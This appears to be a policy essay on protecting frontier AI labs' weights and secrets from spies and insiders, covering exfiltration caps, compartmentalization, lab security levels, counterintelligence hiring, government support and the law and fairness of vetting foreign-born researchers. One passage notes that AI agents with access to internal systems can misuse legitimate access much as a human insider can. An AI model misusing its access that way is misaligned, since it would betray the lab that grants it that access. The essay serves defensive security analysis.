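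A cap on the rate of outbound data helps protect model weights because the files are so large. With a cap of ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about three and a half days to copy a three-terabyte model, and the security team would have that long to notice. But a one-megabyte description of the training recipe would get out in a tenth of a second, so a cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights.

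Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to its core datasets, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. The company also told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk, as Constantin reported.

Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more of them. It didn't say how often this had happened or whether any of the applicants were hired. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors might put pressure on employees after they join. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this warning doesn't mean that anyone has done so.

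Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that testers in a vulnerability test took 12 hours to reach Anthropic's meeting notes and pay information through a third-party system. Neither is as valuable as a model's weights. But the unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview that spring also got in through an outside company, so Anthropic's suppliers may be easier to attack than its own systems.

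### OpenAI

OpenAI described its protections for model weights in a June 2024 blog post. More than one person had to approve access to the storage holding them, and the research network could send data only to internet addresses on a fixed list.

Most of what the public knows about later changes comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", its name for compartmentalization. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the policy sharply reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive algorithms. OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners and kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection. The company sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a competing model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Futurism reports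 that OpenAI also strengthened physical security at its data centres.

By November 2026, turnstiles closed off parts of OpenAI's offices, and rooms for meeting visitors were in a separate area from private rooms, with different access rules. Staff training covers sexual entrapment, using old cases in which Russia tried to recruit American diplomats. Employees must use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards in case a cleaner is a spy.

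It's unclear how much of OpenAI's research is inside a tent. In 2026, five people told reporters that most of the company's code was in one shared repository, which is close to the opposite of compartmentalization. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI tents a few secret projects and leaves the rest of its code widely readable, which is roughly how the company responded. Despite the office rules, staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in September.

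### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind can use the security systems of its parent company, which has been defending itself against state hackers for much longer than any start-up. Since 2018, one of these systems, Facade, has analysed employees' activity and the documents they open. It looks for actions that don't fit their context, such as an engineer opening files that nobody in a similar job has needed. In a 2024 paper, Google's researchers reported a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, less than a hundredth of the 1% rate in the earlier example of a lab with 5,000 employees.

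Facade was already in use when Linwei Ding copied Google's confidential files, but Google still needed an outside tip to uncover most of the copying. A low rate of false alarms doesn't mean that a system catches most thieves. The Ding trial is one of the few times outsiders have seen a lab's monitoring examined under oath, so more is known about Google's failures than about those of companies that haven't had such a trial.

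Google's staff reporting is better documented publicly. An engineer in its AI division told The New York Times that a woman had approached him at a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was probably a spy. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) says a second person confirmed his account. A member of the security team estimated that such suspected approaches had nearly doubled in a year. That is one person's estimate, and better training would lead to more reports even if the number of spies stayed the same.

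### Meta and xAI

Meta used to publish the weights of its best models, so it had less reason to guard them. Its superintelligence lab now occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, according to the Financial Times, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This should reduce casual leaks within a very large company, but it doesn't stop the lab's own researchers from talking to people outside. The public also knows little about how Meta protects the weights on its servers.

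Even less is known about xAI. The company said in its August 2025 risk framework that its security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. But according to its lawsuit against Xuechen Li, its staff discovered his alleged copying only after he had left.

### Promises against RAND's levels

RAND's level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 most state operations, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The table compares these levels with the policies the labs published in 2025, some of which they have since revised. RAND hasn't graded the policies, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

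| Lab | Whom the policy aims to stop | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the best-placed insiders | Most of level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on how dangerous the model is | Recommends levels 2 to 4 |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | About level 3 |
| OpenAI | Lists types of control, not types of attacker | None stated |
| Meta | Hackers and thieves, as far as protection is feasible and commercially practicable | None stated |

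In May 2025, shortly before it began applying the third tier of its policy, Anthropic changed the policy so that the tier no longer had to cover employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or insiders working for a state. This exception matters because these insiders are among the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it. But it addresses these recommendations to the whole field, and warns that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them.

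Nobody outside the labs has published a systematic inspection of their security, so estimates of it are informed guesses. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, put most labs between levels 2 and 3 in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Thiergart gave a similar estimate in May 2025 but allowed that a few labs might have begun some level 4 work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at roughly level 3 in 2026. If all three are right, the labs advanced by less than one level in about two years.

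The consultancy Gladstone AI criticised the labs' defences in a 2024 assessment, which the US State Department said didn't necessarily represent official views. Gladstone's Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that people in the industry reassured themselves that nobody could have stolen anything, since no Chinese model had matched theirs on public rankings. But a thief might lack the chips to use what it stole, or might keep the resulting model secret.

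No lab says it has reached level 5. Ladish guessed that doing so would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent this much when its competitors did not would fall behind. It may be cheaper to protect only finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 data centers for running trained models, which engineers could build now with proven technology. They would have data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, along with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. These limits might suit a government that wants to run one model safely, but researchers who change their code every day could hardly work under them.

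A lab's insider-risk planning now also needs to cover AI agents with access to its internal systems, since they can misuse legitimate access much as a person can.

### Hiring people who used to catch spies

In 2022, Ladish and one colleague were Anthropic's entire security team, and both worked on it part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen members. The company has also begun hiring for counterintelligence, with nine hires in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI's counterintelligence hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia made 16. These hiring figures come from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs and depend on which jobs it counts as counterintelligence.

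The increase is smaller relative to the labs' growth. If nobody left and Anthropic had no such staff before 2024, its counterintelligence team grew about 143%, from 23 people at the end of 2025 to 56 in November 2026. Zeki Data estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff were growing by 152% a year. Anthropic may therefore have about as many counterintelligence staff per researcher as it did a year earlier, although each researcher's knowledge has probably become more valuable.

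Some of the recruits come from American intelligence agencies. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic has hired people from these agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, is on its board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Directors and advisers can help the labs make contacts in Washington, but they don't monitor who gets access to the research.

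OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator who can run complex cases for months, combining computer logs and entry records with public information and interviews. The investigator would also check hardware, software and suppliers. Candidates need eight years' experience and an American security clearance, according to Huxiu, and the salary is $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. At Anthropic, one advertised job involves studying state-backed hacking groups, and another includes sensitive interviews with staff.

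The labs may be struggling to fill the jobs they advertise. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. He has an interest in saying so because he sells similar expertise, but rising pay supports his claim.

Companies can also ignore their security specialists, especially when the concern is about an executive. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise a concern, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. He recommends giving other people a way to intervene. Huxiu reports that security teams usually have no veto, so a chief executive could overrule them.

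### What secrecy costs the researchers

Tents, which limit a project to approved staff, slow people down. When OpenAI was developing a model called Strawberry internally, it told staff not to discuss the project in open areas unless they were sure that their colleagues officially belonged to it. One employee complained that "you either had everything or nothing", according to Design & Reuse. This is also a poor way to divide up secrets, because someone who needs a single result must either go without it or learn about the whole project. RAND's method would give them only the result.

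Thiergart wants the labs to reach level 5, but thinks the extreme compartmentalization used in many secret government programmes would reduce the labs' productivity too much. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss. Teams would probably repeat failed experiments they hadn't heard about, which is expensive when each run needs thousands of chips.

The labs also publish less, and a six-month embargo like Google DeepMind's is long in a field where some methods are useful for only a few months. University researchers lose results that they could have tested and improved. Publishing less also hurts the labs' own staff, because researchers use published papers to prove their ability to future employers. This might keep some people from leaving, but it could also deter good candidates from joining.

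Warnings about spies can make colleagues suspicious of each other. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave staff advice ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to The New York Times. Some companies had discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a rule would penalise people for their marital status, and it would not have applied to the married chief executive at the centre of the Nvidia affair. Leak investigations can also frighten innocent people. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation, according to Huxiu. Their former colleagues may now hesitate to discuss technical problems with other teams.

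The most serious drawback of these restrictions may be that fewer people can check whether a model is safe. Suppose one researcher in twenty would recognise a particular flaw in its safety tests. If 1,000 researchers can read the results, about 50 could spot the flaw, but if only 40 can, there is a 13% chance that none would. The people with access have usually worked on the same project for months, so they may also miss the same flaws.

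People outside the lab have even less information. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its published assessment, but METR's readers had to trust METR's account of it.

A lab can recover much of this at little risk by giving safety reviewers access to every tent. In the same example, adding ten reviewers who each have a 30% chance of spotting the flaw would cut the chance that everyone misses it from 13% to less than 1%. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret in a year, the ten reviewers would raise the yearly risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. The lab would have to guard them closely, because their access to every project would make them attractive targets.

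### What only a government can supply

A company can watch its own computers, but it can't lawfully intercept a foreign spy's messages, get a search warrant or arrest anyone. It also can't recruit a source inside a foreign intelligence service, and such a source can be decisive. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence, and routine monitoring never caught him. Lawfare recounts that the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. A lab with a similarly careful spy on its staff might not find out until a government learned about the spy from a foreign source.

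Former officials asked for more of this help at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because agencies moved resources to counterterrorism after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said AI could also help detect human spying. These were informed opinions, and Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no new evidence of thefts from labs.

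Defense One also pointed out that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it has for quantum technology. Recent presidential orders direct the FBI and intelligence agencies to improve the protection of quantum computing research.

The US government's main instruction on AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. It gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, test a lab's systems by attacking them, help with personnel vetting, and do security research that companies can't do alone. They may also offer technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

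Several of these would fill gaps. For example, a lab can learn more about level 4 or 5 attacks from a government team, because state hackers have tools that ordinary testers lack. But the memorandum says only that partnerships "may include" such help, and it gives companies no right to demand it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the scheme is voluntary, as is a proposed clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The relevant part of the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish what they have done, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they met the deadline.

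Defence contractors already have a reporting system that the labs could use. Companies with security clearances report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which looks for patterns across the industry. In its 2026 report, the agency counted more than 22,000 of these reports and identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreigners had sought sensitive information or technology. The year before, it identified some 2,700 incidents from about 32,000 reports.

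### Are there enough spy-hunters?

Federal agencies may have less capacity to help than the memorandum implies. Lucas (2026) reports in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* that the FBI's counterintelligence squads have shrunk sharply because the administration is concentrating on violent crime and immigration. The government has reassigned thousands of agents to immigration cases, according to Marcus in *‘Patel needs to wake up’*. A letter from the office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi cites reports that specialists on hostile countries take turns doing immigration work, which has given foreign operatives "greater room to maneuver".

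Other offices have shrunk. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center compiles information on spying campaigns across the country, including Chinese efforts to recruit scientists. Government Executive (2025) reported in September that the center had gone from five directors to one and that officials expected severe budget cuts. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the justice and commerce departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Six people told The New York Times that the Trump administration later disbanded it.

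The administration disputes claims of neglect. In July 2026 the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). A White House official told the Times that the government had taken enforcement and counterintelligence actions to protect American technology. In November the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force, though its stated purpose is to prevent foreign states and criminals from misusing advanced AI, not to protect the labs.

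Both sides' facts could be correct, because arrests often come years after an investigation begins. Yanjun Xu had been approaching aviation experts for more than four years when police arrested him in Belgium. So a bureau that moved its specialists to other work in 2025 could still make many arrests in 2026 from older cases, and the effect of the cuts might not appear until later. None of these reports gives the number of agents assigned to AI labs, which would be the most useful figure.

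### Is it easier to help a few large labs?

An agency with few experts can protect each organization better when there are fewer organizations to cover. If it had 30 officers who understood AI research, it could assign ten to each of three labs. With 60 start-ups, each officer would have to cover two companies.

Large labs are also better at receiving government help. An official can't give a classified warning to someone without a clearance, and OpenAI is hiring an investigator who already has one. A former FBI agent in charge of a lab's security will know whom to call and what the bureau needs to open a case, while a start-up's founder may not know which agency to contact.

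Officials may not know about the start-up either. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that a young company can become strategically important within months, and that Washington has no systematic way to notice. Noticing should be easier in AI than in most fields, because when a well-known researcher leaves a frontier lab and raises a billion dollars, newspapers report it the same week. The new company may hold valuable secrets before it has built anything.

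If agencies helped only the largest labs, they would strengthen the companies that can best afford their own defences, while spinouts and data suppliers with some of the same secrets stayed exposed to spies. The labs' hiring could make this worse, because each experienced agent who joins a lab leaves one fewer to protect everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together made 71 counterintelligence hires in 2026, mostly at salaries that neither a small company nor the FBI can easily match.

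A lab may also hesitate to accept the government's help with security. The memorandum that offers this help also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might not want the same department testing its networks or advising on its staff. If there were only three labs, each would have more power to refuse, though the government would also have more reason to insist.

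Feith proposes help that grows with a company's importance. A promising start-up would get a named contact, better warnings and a voluntary security assessment. It would take on stricter duties later if it received classified information or sensitive contracts. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given security level. A small lab could qualify for either without merging with a larger one, but an agency would first have to inspect its security, and inspections require the same scarce specialists.

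## Should labs vet researchers, and what does it cost?

Labs have good reason to thoroughly vet the few people who can copy model weights or read the most valuable training methods, and much less reason to investigate everyone else. Deep checks take time and money, and a ban on foreign staff would remove many of the people who build the models. Even thorough vetting misses some spies. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach companies that use AI agents, describes the risk from human insiders as hard to manage despite decades of effort.

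### Four kinds of vetting

An ordinary background check happens once, before someone starts work. The employer, or a firm it hires, confirms the applicant's identity, degrees, previous jobs and criminal record. This catches some liars but reveals little about what an honest applicant might do later. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying its files.

Under continuing review, a lab repeats the questions during employment and vets people with more access more thoroughly. An engineer who moved from a lab's website team to the team that stores model weights would have to answer new questions about debts, outside income and foreign travel. CTech, an Israeli news site, cites a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI have tightened their checks on existing staff as well as applicants.

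A government clearance investigation is more thorough than a lab's own vetting, because federal investigators can use intelligence that no company has. But a lab can't get clearances for its whole research team. The government grants them to people who need classified information, almost always citizens, and most work at a frontier lab isn't classified.

Exclusion by nationality is the crudest method, since it doesn't involve investigating anyone. The US government briefly imposed something close to it on Anthropic in 2026. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel write in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. An unnamed source quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about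 Chinese access*, said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that the same rule at every lab would make frontier models unprofitable and might make developing them illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. News reports described access as limited to American citizens or nationals. But in export law, "foreign person" doesn't include permanent residents or refugees, so the letter affected fewer employees than a citizens-only rule would have.

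### What American law lets a lab ask

Export-control law limits whom a company may share certain technology with, while employment law limits how it may choose its staff. Employers have got into trouble by confusing the two.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial technology with possible military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), and the company may need a licence. It doesn't need one to share the technology with "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The US Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that neither set of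 regulations contains hiring rules, so an employer can't use them to justify restricting a job to citizens.

US law forbids employment discrimination by national origin. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* protects anyone with permission to work, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act contains a similar ban for employers with 15 or more staff. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids discrimination by citizenship status, but the US Department of Justice's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists only citizens, nationals, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents as protected. The list excludes workers on temporary visas, who include many AI researchers.

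Suppose three engineers born in Shenzhen apply for a job that involves controlled technology. One is an American citizen, one recently became a permanent resident, and one has a work visa. The lab may ask all three to prove their status if it asks everyone it considers for that job. It can share the technology with the citizen and the permanent resident without a licence, and it can't reject either of them for being born in China. It may need a licence before the engineer with the visa can start, and the ban on citizenship-status discrimination doesn't oblige it to wait for one. But if the lab rejected only Chinese visa-holders, they could still claim national-origin discrimination.

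Title VII has an exception for national security. According to a letter from the EEOC, the agency that enforces the law, the exception covers requirements imposed by a federal statute or executive order. A lab's own worries about Chinese or Saudi applicants do not qualify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship requirements* (2014), even a rule about citizenship violates Title VII if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

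The courts have said little about how these laws fit together. In 2023 the government sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that for years it had refused to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs because it wrongly believed export law required this (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*). SpaceX went to a federal court in Texas, which froze the case that November. In February 2025 the government dropped the case with prejudice, which means it can't bring the same claim again (US Department of Justice, *Order Confirming Dismissal*, 2025). No judge had decided whether SpaceX discriminated.

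General Motors also settled, after requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports. It agreed to stop and to keep its export checks separate from its checks on permission to work, the National Law Review reported. Companies can also face legal action for favouring foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* cites a $14 million settlement with Facebook over its alleged visa and green-card practices. In November 2025 the EEOC published guidance specifically on discrimination against American workers, but confirmed that the law protects every national-origin group equally (McCants-Goldman (2025), in *EEOC Publishes Guidance on Discrimination Against American Nationals in Employment*).

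The safest course for a lab is therefore to ask everyone who applies for a sensitive job the same questions, such as whether they have a second employer, foreign funding or large debts.

### Matching the check to the access

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to copy defence contractors and chip makers, which have employed foreign engineers under deemed-export rules for decades. These companies write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

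Khawam and Schnabel want labs to extend the usual plan by logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. In most industries, a log of who opened which file is enough, but an AI model can produce controlled information that no file contains, for example when an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon.

The depth of vetting would depend on the harm an employee could do.

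| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking ability | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | The most rigorous review, which for the most sensitive jobs would include a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

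The term "substantive contacts" comes from a section of the arms regulations under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. Reviewers look for regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on. For the most sensitive jobs, the lab would borrow from the federal guidelines for security clearances, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

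Some employees would still need a licence. Exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries, but China has no comparable exception. Each application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work while it is pending. The arms regulations are stricter, because under them the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would keep those employees away from tests designed to produce weapons information, but let them use the models for other work.

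California law complicates the deeper checks. An employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest using the vetting help offered in the June 2026 presidential memorandum, with federal agencies keeping the sensitive information and sending the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's disclosure rules for a narrow set of jobs.

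Their proposal is much better than a ban, but it is less neutral than it looks. A researcher who phones her parents in Chengdu every Sunday has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, so nearly every Chinese-born employee in a sensitive job would need extra scrutiny. Reviewers would have to treat that contact as a reason to ask more questions rather than as a mark against her. A secret recommendation is also hard to challenge. If an agency confused her with someone else of the same name, she and the lab might never find out.

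### The argument after the OpenAI arrest

*Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Abdulrahman Alfozan after his arrest in October 2026, and that he denies bugging the room. Dwoskin and colleagues reported in The Washington Post that the case revived the dispute among technology leaders over foreign hiring.

Those who see foreign hiring as a security risk have a serious case. A background check depends on records, and an American investigator can confirm a criminal record in Ohio much more easily than a family's ties to officials in Riyadh or Beijing. Some governments can also coerce even a loyal employee by threatening relatives at home.

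But labs depend on foreign researchers. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, who called them a "national strategic asset", has said that roughly half of the company's research team are not US persons, according to ClearanceJobs. Permanent residents count as US persons, so the share born abroad is presumably higher. In 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to CSET figures that Khawam and Schnabel cite. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that most people in the country with PhD-level AI expertise were born abroad.

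A lab that dismissed half its researchers would lose far more knowledge than most spies could steal, and many of the people it dismissed would take that knowledge to another country. Before June, administration officials nevertheless suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. Industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order. The government has shown less interest in recruiting such people. Asked how the administration would attract the best AI talent, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios talked mostly about electricians and other skilled trades, according to Lawfare.

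### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage aimed largely at one group of researchers, from November 2018 to February 2022. The department never defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so outsiders had to compile their own list. In December 2021 Guo, Aloe and Hao of MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open, often because the defendant was abroad.

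Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or appointments, and several failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest. A jury convicted Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

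Sternstein (2026) goes too far in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* by writing that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and dropped nearly all the charges. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber was convicted, and Song Guo Zheng, an immunology researcher at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators and received 37 months in prison. But their crimes were mostly false statements and tax offences, and neither was convicted of stealing secrets.

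The campaign frightened many scientists who hadn't been accused of anything. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who had tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country, although 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer the survey. An earlier survey of 1,949 scientists, by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, found that 51% of those of Chinese descent feared government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others.

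There are signs that this fear changed what scientists did. Xie and colleagues also analysed the affiliations on more than 200 million papers and found a steady rise in Chinese-origin scientists returning to China, though better jobs there and the pandemic could explain part of that. Jia and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 scientists to measure the effects of a related campaign, the foreign-influence investigations that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. Researchers who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive afterwards than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

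These studies cover academics, many of whom depend on federal grants. A lab's security team can't put anyone in prison, so its vetting should cause less fear. But an employee on a work visa who loses their job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

### How well does nationality predict theft?

Nationality is some evidence of espionage risk. In Nowrasteh's count, foreign-born residents were about six times as likely as native-born residents to be identified as spies. That ratio may partly reflect where investigators looked, but suppose it holds at a lab.

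If a lab has 5,000 employees, half of them foreign-born, and five steal secrets each year, about four of the five will be foreign-born. Replacing all 2,500 foreign-born employees with native-born ones, if that were legal, would reduce the number of thieves from five to between one and two, but nearly all the people dismissed would be innocent. If the lab instead kept everyone but let only 60 people see its best training method, it could expect a thief among those 60 about once in 17 years, at the average rate. Limiting access therefore protects the method much better than limiting nationality, and it doesn't require the lab to replace anyone.

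Spies could also get around a nationality rule. Citizens spy too, as Herbig's cases show, and an intelligence service that knew a lab employed only citizens would recruit citizens. North Korean workers already pose as Americans. The rule also would not stop an American from taking files to an American competitor.

Suspecting a researcher of disloyalty can help a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had worked on American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. He might have left even if officials had trusted him, but they lost any chance of keeping him by treating him this way.

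The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar danger in research funding. A scientist whom the government refuses to fund on security grounds still has the idea, and now knows that foreign militaries might want it. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and recommends safeguards only in clearly defined sensitive fields.

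If two engineers are equally honest but a hostile state could detain the parents of only one, that one is easier to coerce, and vetting that ignored the difference would be incomplete. The lab can ask everyone with access to its weights whether anybody could put pressure on them, without asking where they were born. It can make sure that no vulnerable employee can release the weights alone, and arrange in advance whom they should call if threatened. These precautions also help against other kinds of pressure, such as an American employee's gambling debts. They work only if employees can admit to a vulnerability without losing their jobs.

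### Large labs, small labs and the people they reject

A large lab can afford to vet its researchers properly. Suppose a deep review costs $20,000 per person. A lab with 5,000 employees that reviews the 60 with the most sensitive access would spend $1.2 million, or $240 per employee. At a 20-person start-up where everyone can open the weights, the same review would cost $400,000, or $20,000 per employee. The large lab can also separate its investigators from its managers, apply written standards and hear appeals. A start-up founder with a bad feeling about a candidate may simply hire someone else. The smallest teams have more legal freedom to do so, because the federal ban on citizenship-status discrimination applies only to employers with at least four employees.

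Size doesn't guarantee careful reviews, though. Sternstein reports that a watchdog found the Pentagon had two people overseeing checks for foreign ties on 27,000 research awards. If both did only this full-time, they would have about nine minutes a year for each award. The Pentagon now plans to use automated screening. David Cattler, who used to run the agency that vets people for clearances, considers such tools useful for finding patterns but wants human analysts to judge context and intent. Software may flag a scientist for having written papers with colleagues in Beijing, although under the Pentagon's rules that alone isn't enough to refuse funding.

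If a reviewer has doubts about an engineer, a large lab can also give them work that doesn't involve its most valuable secrets instead of refusing them a job. A start-up may have no such work to offer.

Nobody has published data on where people go after a lab rejects them, but many probably find work at other AI companies, which could cancel out the benefit of vetting. Suppose a would-be thief has a 10% chance of success at a well-guarded lab and a 40% chance at a spinout with equally valuable secrets. If more than a quarter of the thieves the lab rejects join such a spinout, more secrets will leak than if the lab had hired them all.

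Labs could share the names of people they reject so that other labs don't hire them. But in an industry with three employers, one lab's mistake would then effectively ban an innocent researcher from the profession without a trial. A lab can avoid much of the problem by keeping people it has doubts about in less sensitive jobs, where it can still benefit from their work and they have less reason to leave.
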